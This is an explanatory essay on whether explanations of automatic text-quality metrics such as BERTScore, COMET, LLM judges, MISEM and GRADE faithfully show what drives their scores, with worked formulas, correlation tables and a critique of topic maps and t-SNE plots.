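# Do explanations of automatic evaluation metrics show what drives the score?

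## What automatic metrics compute and what an explanation of a score claims

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text. Developers of translation, summarisation and question-answering systems rely on metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and they want a score every time they change something. Much of the research on explaining these scores concerns machine translation, where a metric receives the translation along with the source text, a reference for comparison (usually a human translation), or both.

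Older metrics count overlap. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Anyone can redo the calculation by hand, and its faults are easy to see. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares "people like" with the reference, while the paraphrase shares only "cars".

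Neural metrics use a language model to compute the score. They handle paraphrase much better than metrics like BLEU, but nobody can follow the computation by eye. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation*, suspect that this opacity is one reason why so many researchers still report BLEU. Explanations such as highlighted words, lists of errors and written reasons are meant to address the problem by showing why the score came out as it did, but they may be wrong even when the score is right.

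### Three kinds of neural metric

BERTScore compares two texts by their tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The metric then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. It is not trained on quality ratings. Its raw values are hard to interpret on their own. Leiter and colleagues recall a group of researchers who distrusted BERTScore because it gave 0.74 to a nonsensical output. BERTScore's values fall within a narrow range, so 0.74 may be an ordinary score for bad text.

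COMET learns from people. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained a model to predict the rating that a human would give. The model encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately, each into a single sentence embedding. Call these s, h and r. It then assembles a longer list of numbers:

x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Here ⊙ multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute difference. The list x holds the embeddings of the translation and the reference, plus products and differences that reflect how the translation differs from the source and the reference. A small network turns x into one number. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between that number and the human rating.

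Most of the human ratings available for training neural metrics are still direct assessments, which give only a single score for a whole segment, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) points out. Training on these scores rewards a model equally whether it predicts the right score by finding the mistakes or in some other way.

The newest kind is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. The setup can be just a prompt template. For the 2025 round of WMT, the annual machine translation conference, the organisers sent one prompt to twelve publicly available models and recorded their scores, without fine-tuning or worked examples. More elaborate judges write more than a score. TransRubric, described in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), checks a translation against a rubric, lists each issue with its type and severity, and gives a score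 from 0 to 100.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, so the validation depends heavily on how people produce those ratings. The usual standard is the version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document and highlight every error they find, up to five per segment. They give each error a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale conventions) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score and a minor error adds 1, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and matters of taste add nothing. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25, the worst possible score,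 and a perfect segment scores zero. The final score is the average over the annotators.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. In the original WMT 2020 ratings for English to German, one of the three human translations ranked last out of ten, but under MQM all three took the top places.

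Most of the 2025 WMT ratings followed a different protocol, called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the annotator marks errors and then chooses a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. No formula derives the score from the marked errors.

With ratings in hand, the comparison runs at two levels. For segments, the question is whether the metric puts different translations of the same source in the order that the raters did. For systems, it is whether the metric's average scores rank whole translation systems as people rank them. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report both, averaged over fourteen language pairs, with 1 as full agreement. Five of their 2025 results:

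| Metric | What the score comes from | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | similarity of embeddings to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character strings shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET22 | model trained on ratings; source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| sentinel-cand | model trained on ratings; translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge; source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |

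That year was unusual in having long, deliberately difficult segments, and string matching did better than expected. The Hunyuan team reprints 2026 results that use a different segment-level measure. In those results, an LLM judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scores highest at both levels, with 0.736 for segments and 0.924 for systems. COMET22 scores 0.610 and 0.862, and BERTScore scores 0.496 and 0.858.

None of these figures shows how a metric computes its scores, because any two procedures that produce the same scores have the same correlation with human ratings. YiSi-1 compares embeddings from a language model and chrF counts strings of characters, yet in the table their agreement with human raters differs by at most 0.004.

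The sentinel-cand row reports a metric designed as a probe, which deliberately receives only the translation, without a source or reference. It can therefore detect text that resembles what people mark down, but not mistranslation itself. At the segment level, it still agreed with the raters about as well as GPT-4.1 did. It did far worse at the system level, so the segment-level result does not show that GPT-4.1 works the same way. But the result does show that a program can reach a segment-level figure of 0.49 without reading the source, and any explanation that attributed that program's score to lost meaning would be false.

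Metrics that pass the same validation also disagree with each other. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports correlations between different metrics' paragraph scores. For Czech to German, two LLM judges that share a prompt correlate at 0.73, but the one running on GPT-4.1 correlates at only 0.44 with xCOMET, a trained metric that also marks error spans. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the two correlations are 0.74 and 0.27. The scores from GPT-4.1 and xCOMET therefore depend in good part on different things.

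Human scores are noisy as well. When ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations for the Hunyuan team, their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. Metrics also struggle to rank translations that are all fairly good. In *In the Blind* (2026), three neural metrics agreed with human preference on only 56 to 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The score itself may therefore be wrong on a single close comparison, and an explanation of it would carry that error in addition to any of its own.

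### Where a wrong explanation is costly

People choose systems by metric scores, and they read explanations to decide whether to trust a score. In the 2025 WMT round, some systems translated English into Serbian in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, or into Modern Standard Arabic when it called for Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave many of these outputs close to zero. Lavie and colleagues report that the automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation had let them through. Someone who saw a list of accuracy errors and concluded that the filter checked whether a translation was usable would have had no reason to look for these failures.

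Developers also use explanations to repair metrics. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, computed attributions (a number for each token's share in the score) for COMET and found that they often missed wrong numbers, wrong names and flipped negations. They took this as a sign of a weakness in COMET, plausibly caused by encoding the three texts separately. Other researchers had found similar weaknesses by other methods, which supports this interpretation. Without such support, a developer who acts on an attribution that does not reflect the metric's computation will try to fix a problem the metric does not have. Leiter and colleagues add that a convincing explanation can also do harm by persuading developers that a faulty metric works.

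The third use is training. Some developers make a metric's score part of the reward when they train a translation system, so the system learns to do whatever raises the score. To look for this effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison on a smaller set of translation systems that had probably never been tuned on a metric. COMET22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU, which hardly anyone optimises for any more, stayed at 0.77. The largest rise was sentinel-cand's, from 0.572 to 0.684. Tuned systems may have learned to write text that looks good on its own, but sentinel-cand and COMET also learned from much the same ratings, which alone could make their errors correlate. A developer who trusts an explanation that attributes the score to accuracy will expect training to improve accuracy, but if the score actually depends on fluency, training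 will improve fluency instead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a separate program trained on explanations written by people will learn to sound like a person explaining a verdict, but nothing in that training connects its explanations to the model that reached the verdict.

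For translation metrics, Leiter and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented case. The English source "Things became complicated" is translated as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The verb should be "wurden", since "bekamen" means "received". This is a common mistake because "bekommen" resembles "become". The metric gives the translation 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. One explanation of the score is that "became" is wrongly translated as "bekamen", but a reader can easily infer the meaning. Another is that the words "Die Dinge" have eight letters.

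Both explanations fit the only observation available, a single sentence with a single score. Any translator will prefer the one about the verb, because it mentions a real error and the mark seems about right for an error of that size. Letter counts are an absurd measure of quality, but a badly built metric may well use them. A reader can confirm only that the verb is wrong and that the words have eight letters, so a closer reading of either explanation will not show what this metric did.

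The two explanations make different predictions only when the text changes. If "wurden" replaces "bekamen", the letter count predicts that the score stays at 0.8, while the verb explanation predicts a rise. If "Die Sachen", which also means "the things" and has nine letters, replaces "Die Dinge", the letter count predicts 0.9. Testing these predictions requires running the metric on the changed texts.

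Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this kind of case that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct answers written by people, because those record what the model ought to have done. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and would make better decisions, although every highlight would misrepresent what mattered to the model.

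Many users, however, do not care how the metric works. A translator who wants to know which words to correct needs a list of real errors. Leiter and colleagues argue that if the score is right and an expert finds the explanation convincing, the explanation very probably describes the translation correctly, and faithfulness is useful but not essential. That seems right for post-editing, language learning and helping human annotators. But repairing a metric or checking it for social bias requires a faithful explanation, because the metric itself is being examined.

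Explanations also differ in scope. Some concern a single score, such as the claim that a translation lost points because of a particular verb. Others concern a metric's general behaviour. For example, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that COMET may in some cases make little use of the source and rely on the reference. Evidence for one kind of claim is poor evidence for the other. A metric that usually makes little use of the source may still have relied on it for a particular sentence, and convincing explanations of several individual scores do not establish a general rule.

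How well an explanation shows what drives a score is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happens in a large network, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input. That is hard to test, partly because people who ask what a score rests on may be asking different things.

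### Three meanings of "the basis of a score"

Write x for everything the metric receives, z for the intermediate values it computes on the way, and s for the score. A metric first turns the texts into intermediate values, z = f(x), and then turns those values into a score, s = g(z). In BERTScore, z holds the similarities between tokens, and g picks the best matches and averages them. "The basis of the score" may then refer to

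- the arithmetic, g, by which the intermediate values give the score;
- the dependence of s on the words in x, that is, how the score would change if a word changed;
- the computation inside the model, the steps by which f produces those intermediate values.

Sometimes the arithmetic behind a score is fully known. In its 2026 error-detection task, WMT (2026) uses a fixed rule to convert each list of errors that a program submits into a score. The score starts at 100, loses 10 for every major error and 2.5 for every minor one, and cannot fall below zero. A single major error that covers the whole segment also gives zero. If a program marks only "bekamen", as a major error, the score is 90, and the explanation reads "90, because 'bekamen' mistranslates 'became'."

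This is correct as an account of the arithmetic and needs no experiment to confirm it. The list has one entry, which deducts 10 points, and without it the score would be 100.

Whether the score depends on the wrong verb is a separate question, which can be tested by replacing "bekamen" with "wurden" and running the program again. If the program then lists no errors, the score did depend on the wrong verb. But a program could instead mark the verb as a major error in any sentence that lacks a final full stop, as this one does. It would then mark "wurden" too, and the score would still be 90. Adding the full stop would raise the score to 100, even with "bekamen" left in place. The explanation would correctly show the arithmetic behind the score but misidentify what in the text caused the deduction.

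In a better program, the score does rise to 100 when "wurden" replaces "bekamen". The explanation is then right about the arithmetic and right that the verb mattered. It also says that "bekamen" mistranslates "became", which suggests that the model compared the German with the English. But the model may instead work like sentinel-cand and have responded to "bekamen kompliziert" as a phrase that no German would write. Substituting an unrelated English source would reveal this, because the program would still mark the same single error. Other differences are harder to detect from scores alone. One model might represent what the two verbs mean, while another might have learned from its training data that "became" and "bekamen" are a bad pair. The two could give identical scores for this sentence and for every small variation a tester is likely to try. Distinguishing them requires testing other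 sentences or examining the model's internal computation.

An explanation can also misdescribe how a score was produced and still be useful. For example, someone might say that an ESA rating is 70 because the annotator marked three errors. The annotator sets the rating by hand on a slider, so it isn't calculated from the errors. But *In the Blind* reports a correlation of −0.69 between the number of errors annotators mark and their ratings, so the explanation is a decent rough guide to what lowers the rating.

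How well the arithmetic explains a score depends on the kind of metric. BERTScore's arithmetic is simple enough to display, and Leiter and colleagues count the metric among those that are explainable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such a label needs testing like any other claim. BERTScore needs this testing because each embedding carries information from the rest of its sentence, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the similarity between two words can change when a third word does. COMET's last step can also be written out exactly, but it passes a long list of unlabelled numbers through another network, so writing it out would explain nothing. With an LLM judge, it may not even be clear that there is a g. If the model writes a list of errors and then a score, the score need not follow from the list.

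## Topic maps of a summary and the score they are meant to explain

A topic map groups the content of one text into topics and shows how another text relates to them. If a set of news articles covers a flood, the rescue effort and a quarrel over who should have repaired the dam, a map can show that a summary of them never mentions the dam. Some metrics compute their score from the same topics, so a reader might naturally take the map to explain why the score is high or low.

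MISEM, a metric for summaries, is a good test of that reading because its whole calculation fits into fourteen lines of pseudocode. In *Towards Interpretable Summary Evaluation via Allocation of Contextual Embeddings*, Schaper, Lohse and colleagues (2022) present it as a remedy for metrics that give a single number without explanation. They write of its "inherent interpretability" and supply a toolbox of displays.

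### How MISEM computes a score

MISEM needs no human-written summary. It compares a summary directly with the articles that the summary is supposed to condense, in ten steps:

1. MISEM splits the articles into sentences, and a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding.
2. Sentence-BERT also produces an embedding for every token in the summary.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the article sentences into topics. It starts with every sentence in a group of its own and merges similar groups until the remaining ones are too far apart.
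4. Each topic gets a weight equal to its share of the sentences. A topic with 12 of 24 sentences has a weight of 0.5.
5. MISEM averages the sentence embeddings in each topic to find the topic's centre.
6. It computes the cosine between every summary token and every topic centre. The cosine is a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1.
7. For each token, a softmax turns the cosines into positive shares that sum to one across the topics.
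8. MISEM adds up each topic's shares over all the tokens, which gives a total for the topic.
9. Another softmax turns the topic totals into final shares, which again sum to one.
10. The score is the sum of the final shares, each multiplied by the weight of its topic.

Write c for the cosine between token i and topic t, and w for the topic's weight. Steps 7 to 10 are then

p(t,i) = exp c(t,i) / Σᵤ exp c(u,i)

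s(t) = Σᵢ p(t,i)

q(t) = exp s(t) / Σᵤ exp s(u)

m = Σₜ w(t) q(t)

The pseudocode does not specify whether the softmax in step 7 runs across topics or tokens, but according to the accompanying text it normalises the values for each token, which means it runs across topics. A softmax across tokens would make no sense, because every topic total would equal one and all summaries of the same articles would get the same score.

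Schaper and colleagues kept both softmax steps because they found that each improved the results. They give no figures for the score without them.

### What the user sees

The toolbox has two displays. One is a rotating three-dimensional scatter plot in which each ball is a sentence from the articles, coloured by topic. Hovering over a ball shows its sentence. The toolbox reduces the embeddings to three dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method for drawing such plots.

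The other display shows the articles and the summary side by side. When the user picks a topic, the tool highlights the topic's sentences in yellow and the summary tokens that best reflect it in green. A token turns green if its cosine similarity with the topic passes a threshold that the user can adjust. Schaper and colleagues suggest starting with the plot to see what the articles are about, then using the highlights to find what the summary lacks. They also illustrate the method with a flow diagram that connects the summary to its topics, and propose adding an interactive version later.

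The highlights use the cosines from step 6. The plot uses only the article sentences, so it looks the same whether the summary is good, bad, or missing. Whether either display explains the score therefore depends on how much happens in steps 7 to 10.

### What the formula rewards

Step 7 discards information about how close the summary is to the articles. With three topics, a token with cosines of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives each topic a third, and so does a token with cosines of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Adding the same amount to all of a token's cosines multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total.

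Now take two whole texts made of such tokens, one with cosines of 0.1 throughout and one with 0.6 throughout. The first could be a soup recipe, about equally remote from everything in the articles. With the threshold at 0.3, the recipe has no green words under any topic, while the other text is green from end to end under all of them. Their scores are equal. (Real text never has exactly equal cosines, so small accidental differences would settle the recipe's score.)

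Step 7 divides exactly one unit per token among the topics, so the topic totals add up to the number of tokens, and a longer summary has larger totals with larger gaps between them. Step 9 applies a softmax, which depends on the size of those gaps. If one topic's total is 2 higher than another's, its final share is e², or about 7.4, times as large, whether the totals are 4 and 2 or 35 and 33.

Here is what that does for a source whose three topics have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

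| Summary tokens | Topic totals | Final shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 / 33 / 32 | 0.84 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.465 |
| 100 | 33 / 35 / 32 | 0.11 / 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.319 |
| 100 | all equal | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 3.5 / 3.3 / 3.2 | 0.39 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.349 |
| 200 | 70 / 66 / 64 | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.496 |

The summaries in the top two rows cover the topics almost identically. Out of 100 units, the largest topic has two fewer in the second row and the next topic has two more. This difference would be too small to notice on a flow diagram with bands as wide as the topic totals. But the score drops from 0.465 to 0.319, which is lower than a summary with no leaning would get. If MISEM skipped step 9 and averaged the weights in proportion to the topic totals, the two summaries would score 0.338 and 0.334.

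Small differences in cosine can produce such a lead. If every token has cosines of 0.29, 0.23 and 0.20 with the three topics, the totals are 35, 33 and 32. The highlights for this summary depend entirely on the threshold. At 0.15 every word is green under every topic, at 0.25 every word is green under the largest topic only, and at 0.35 no word is green. The score is 0.465 at all three thresholds.

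The last two rows of the table keep the proportions of the top row and change only the length. With 10 tokens the score is 0.349, and with 200 it is 0.496. The 200-token summary could be the 100-token one pasted twice, provided that Sentence-BERT processes each sentence separately and so gives a repeated sentence the same embeddings. Schaper and colleagues acknowledge that their metric does not penalise length and so gives no incentive to be concise. Under their formula, extra length also pushes the score further in whichever direction the summary already leans. The summary in the second row leans towards the middle topic, and pasting it twice would lower its score from 0.319 to 0.303.

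The article alone also limits the score. Since the final shares sum to one, the score is a weighted average of the topic weights, so it can't exceed the largest weight or fall below the smallest. If all the topics are the same size, every summary gets the same score, including the soup recipe. This matters for one use Schaper and colleagues have in mind, a quality gate that a summary must pass before a user sees it. A fixed pass mark of 0.4 would let through many summaries of articles with one dominant topic, but none of articles with three equal topics.

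The formula can give a higher score to a summary that omits topics, although the method assumes that topical diversity is vital to a good summary. Suppose each of a summary's 100 tokens has a cosine of 0.6 with one topic and 0.1 with the others. A summary that divides its tokens 50, 30 and 20, exactly in proportion to the topics in the articles, scores 0.493. A summary that devotes all 100 tokens to the largest topic scores 0.500. The highlights would show the omission plainly, even though it slightly raises the score.

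Three topics may be too few, however. Schaper and colleagues list a distance of 0.38 among their best clustering settings. If the algorithm stops merging groups at this distance, any two sentences in the same topic must have a cosine above 0.62. Ten news articles have about 240 sentences, so this strict condition could produce dozens of topics. With more topics, each token's unit is divided among more of them, the gaps between totals shrink, and step 9 has a weaker effect.

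Suppose there are 40 topics, one with 22% of the sentences and the other 39 with 2% each, and all 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.4 with the large topic and 0.2 with each of the others. The large topic's total is then 3.0, against 2.5 for each of the others, and the score is 0.0285. A summary that leaned towards no topic would score 0.025. Pasting the summary twice still raises the score, to 0.0343. The pull towards the largest topic and the dependence on length both remain, but no single topic dominates. The highlights now mislead in the other direction. With the threshold at 0.3, every word is green under the large topic and none is green under the other 39, yet the large topic's final share is only about 4%.

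All of this follows from the printed pseudocode, and the released code may differ from it. IBM hosts the code under the name *MISEM*. Its front page has instructions for installing and starting the metric and the toolbox, but not the formula. If the code rescales the cosines or the totals before a softmax, the numbers above would change, possibly by a lot. Running the program on a summary and on the same summary pasted twice would be a quick way to check.

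### Agreement with human ratings

Schaper and colleagues tested MISEM on TAC'08 and TAC'09, two collections from the Text Analysis Conference that pair each set of ten news articles with more than fifty machine-written summaries. They compared MISEM's scores with a human rating, the Pyramid score, which measures how much of the content that annotators marked as important appears in a summary. On TAC'08, MISEM's correlation with the Pyramid score is 0.404, compared with 0.466 and 0.507 for two rival metrics that also work without human-written summaries.

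Both of those figures need a correction. The 0.466 comes from Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020), in *SUPERT*, but it belongs to a simple variant of their metric, and their best version reached 0.492. The 0.507 belongs to Chen, Li and King (2021), in *A Training-free and Reference-free Summarization Evaluation Metric*. Schaper and colleagues credit it to a different paper and have swapped the columns for the two collections, so the right figure for TAC'08 is 0.500. With these corrections, and with two much simpler baselines that Gao and colleagues measured, the correlations are as follows:

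| Metric | TAC'08 | TAC'09 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' best version | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| SUPERT, best version | 0.492 | 0.454 |
| SUPERT, variant in the comparison | 0.466 | 0.436 |
| MISEM | 0.404 | 0.349 |
| Difference between word distributions | 0.381 | 0.388 |
| Similarity of word counts, with rare words counting more | 0.364 | 0.388 |

Schaper and colleagues tuned their settings on TAC'08, so the 0.349 from TAC'09 is the fairer estimate. On TAC'09, two methods that only count words agree with people slightly better than MISEM does. Their rank correlation is also higher than MISEM's on TAC'09, but lower on TAC'08. So there is little evidence that the topics improve the score, whether or not they explain it.

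These collections also could not have exposed most of the behaviour derived above. TAC summaries have at most 100 words, so length hardly varies. Gao and colleagues compute the correlation separately for each set of articles and average the results. If Schaper and colleagues did the same, differences in the possible range of scores between sets would not affect the result, because each correlation compares only summaries of the same articles.

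The agreement MISEM does have with people may come from news articles repeating what matters, so that the largest topic often contains important content. But a topic's size is a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues tried several ways of selecting important sentences from the articles to compare with a summary. Picking the central sentence of each cluster gave a correlation of at most 0.409 on TAC'08, while taking the first ten sentences of every article gave 0.492. They didn't weight clusters by size, so this isn't a direct test of MISEM's weights, but it suggests that for news a sentence's position is more informative than its cluster.

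### The claim of inherent interpretability

To its credit, MISEM can be inspected. The worked examples were derived entirely from its pseudocode, and nobody could do the same for COMET. Anyone who runs MISEM can look at the topic totals and final shares and see that one topic has 84% of the weight. Schaper and colleagues also openly state their assumptions, including that clusters of sentence embeddings represent topics well and that similarity to these clusters indicates something about quality. They warn that a summary that contradicts the articles can still be measured as very similar to them.

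The highlights can also be useful regardless of the score. An editor who picks the dam topic and finds no green words has good reason to check whether the summary mentions the dam. For this purpose, the cosines only need to be roughly right.

The calculation can be inspected, but the displays leave out its most important part. They show the cosines from step 6, but not how steps 7 to 10 turn those cosines into a score that can be unaffected by how close the summary is to the articles and can rise when the summary neglects smaller topics. A more faithful display would be easy to build. For the summary that scores 0.465, it could show that the three topics contribute 0.422, 0.034 and 0.008. Users would see that the score comes almost entirely from the largest topic. This display would describe the arithmetic correctly, but it would not show which words in the summary put the largest topic ahead.

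Removing the softmax steps would also make the displays match the score more closely. The score could then be an average of the cosines, weighted by topic, and each green word would contribute in proportion to its cosine. Schaper and colleagues preferred the version with softmax, which agreed better with human ratings. That is a reasonable choice for a metric, but it made the highlights a poorer guide to the score.

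Jacovi and Goldberg warned against accepting claims of inherent interpretability without checking them. Their example was attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others in a language model. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of a model's output, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful to how the model produced it.

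Forward simulation, a test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, would suit MISEM well. People see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and try to predict what the model will do. For MISEM, they could look at the highlights for two summaries of the same articles and guess which one scored higher. If the formula works as printed, many would choose a summary with green words under every topic over one that covers only the largest topic, and they would often be wrong. Schaper and colleagues report no forward simulation or other test of faithfulness, and no user study. Their evidence is the correlations and some example screenshots.

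### What a t-SNE plot preserves

The scatter plot contains no information about the summary, so at most it can help explain the topics and their weights. Even for that purpose, it needs careful reading because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method as a way to give each item in a complicated dataset a place on a map of two or three dimensions. It tries to keep neighbours together. For each sentence i, t-SNE gives every other sentence j a share

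p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and σᵢ sets how far sentence i's neighbourhood reaches. The method picks each σᵢ so that every sentence has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the user chooses. It then computes similar shares for the points on the map, using 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points around until the two sets of shares match as well as it can make them.

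When the data has clear, well-separated clusters, t-SNE usually shows them, and there are proofs of this for certain kinds of data. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that any map with well-separated clusters could equally have come from data whose clusters barely differ. As in step 7 of MISEM, the formula for p is a softmax, so adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves every share, and therefore the map, unchanged.

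MISEM's sentence embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × cosine. Suppose that sentences in the same topic have a cosine of 0.8 and sentences in different topics have a cosine of 0.4. The squared distances are then 0.4 and 1.2. In another set of articles, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 1.0 and 1.8. Every squared distance has grown by 0.6, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for both sets, although the second has looser topics that are harder to tell apart. The added 0.6 cancels out before t-SNE places any points, so adding a third dimension to the map does not help.

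Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE can hide outliers. They embedded 2,225 BBC news articles from five categories with a language model, then added 1,100 artificial points far from all the rest. The categories looked as well separated on the map as before, because t-SNE had placed the added points inside the existing clusters. In MISEM's plot, a photo credit or a line of advertising mixed in with the article sentences could likewise appear to belong to one of the topics.

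A smaller number of badly placed points can do much more damage. When Bergam and colleagues instead added 220 points chosen to be close neighbours of many articles at once, a standard measure of how well the map separated the categories fell by about half. These points were adversarial, and ordinary articles may include nothing like them. But *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) describes real datasets in which t-SNE hides strong clusters even without added points. Adjusting the settings did not solve the problem, and a map that fitted better by t-SNE's own measure could show the clusters less well.

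MISEM forms its topics from the full embeddings, and the plot shows them only by colour. Topics whose colours overlap on the plot may be quite distinct, and topics that appear as separate clouds may be nearly the same. A user who changes the clustering to separate overlapping colours could make the topics worse. A list of topics with the number of sentences in each would represent the weights more accurately than the plot and show directly which topic the score is likely to favour.

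### A topic graph whose contribution was measured

Other metrics also use topics to calculate the score, and in one case the developers measured how much the topics contribute. *GRADE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a metric that scores how well a reply fits the conversation before it. One of the metric's two branches uses the language model BERT to encode the conversation and the reply together as a single embedding. The other branch builds a graph of topics.

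To build the graph, GRADE extracts keywords from the conversation and the reply and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts. It gives each keyword an embedding that also includes information from neighbouring concepts. Then it links every keyword in the conversation to every keyword in the reply. Each link's weight is one divided by the number of steps between the two words in ConceptNet, so closely related words have strong links. A neural network passes information along the links and averages the results into an embedding of the whole graph. Another network then combines the embeddings from both branches into a score.

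GRADE learns to score the actual reply in a real conversation higher than a wrong one. Huang and colleagues picked wrong replies that resembled the actual reply in wording or meaning.

They draw the graph in their examples, with thicker lines for stronger links. It looks like an explanation, since a reply with thick lines to the conversation seems to score well because it stays on topic. To find out what the graph adds, they trained versions of GRADE without parts of it, which researchers call an ablation. They trained each version five times and measured its average correlation with human ratings on a collection of everyday dialogues:

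| Version of GRADE | Average correlation | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.281 | 0.008 |
| No weights on the links | 0.273 | 0.007 |
| No neighbouring concepts | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| No graph at all | 0.254 | 0.024 |
| Complete, but trained with random wrong replies | 0.215 | 0.023 |

The graph seems to help GRADE, but not by much. Without it, the metric keeps nine tenths of its agreement with people, and the loss of 0.027 is about as large as the variation between training runs. Choosing the wrong replies at random lowers agreement by more than twice as much, and no picture of the graph shows how they were chosen. The link weights, drawn as line thickness, are the most eye-catching part of the display, but they account for only 0.008.

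Huang and colleagues ran the ablation only on the dialogues that resembled GRADE's training data, where GRADE barely beat the best rival metric, by 0.294 to 0.284. On another collection, ConvAI2, GRADE reached 0.579 and the next best metric 0.290. The graph may be more important on ConvAI2, but they did not run the ablation there.

Their individual examples are harder to interpret. In one, GRADE's score is far from the human rating, and the reply contains no keywords. Links only run between the conversation and the reply, so the graph for this reply has none, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the score is wrong. That's plausible, but the error could come from the BERT branch instead. In another example, the reply is on topic but answers an earlier remark instead of the latest one. GRADE rates it too highly, and the obvious explanation from the graph is that the topics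 match. However, BERT-RUBER, a rival metric that doesn't use a graph, also rates it too highly, so GRADE might have done so without one too.

An ablation cannot settle such cases, because it compares separately trained metrics. A version trained without a graph learns to make fuller use of BERT, and it may give a particular reply a similar score for different reasons. The complete version could therefore rely heavily on its graph even though a version trained without one performs almost as well. Huang and colleagues would have had to change the graph inside the trained metric, keep the text the same, and recompute the score to learn whether the graph raised the score of a particular reply.

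## Word-matching displays and the effect of context

A word-matching display is a grid with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other across the top. Each cell contains a number that measures how similar its two words are. BERTScore computes such a grid for every pair of texts it compares, and the rest of its calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### The score as an average of best matches

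Take the reference "people like foreign cars" and the machine-written text "consumers prefer imports". Suppose that every word is one token and that the cosines between the embeddings are as follows (the values are invented):

| | consumers | prefer | imports | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| like | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| foreign | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
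| cars | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best match | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | |

Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens, here (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.738. Precision is the same average for the tokens of the scored text, (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.783. F1 combines the two into 0.760. For a reference with n tokens x and a scored text with m tokens y, Zhang and colleagues define them as

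recall = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A token can be the best match for several others, as "imports" is for both "foreign" and "cars".

A display that highlights the best matches is completely faithful to the arithmetic, because a reader can recompute the score from the highlighted cells alone. The other cells contribute nothing, so raising the cell for "like" and "consumers" from 0.45 to 0.55 would leave the score unchanged. Raising the cell for "cars" and "imports" by 0.10 would raise recall by exactly 0.025.

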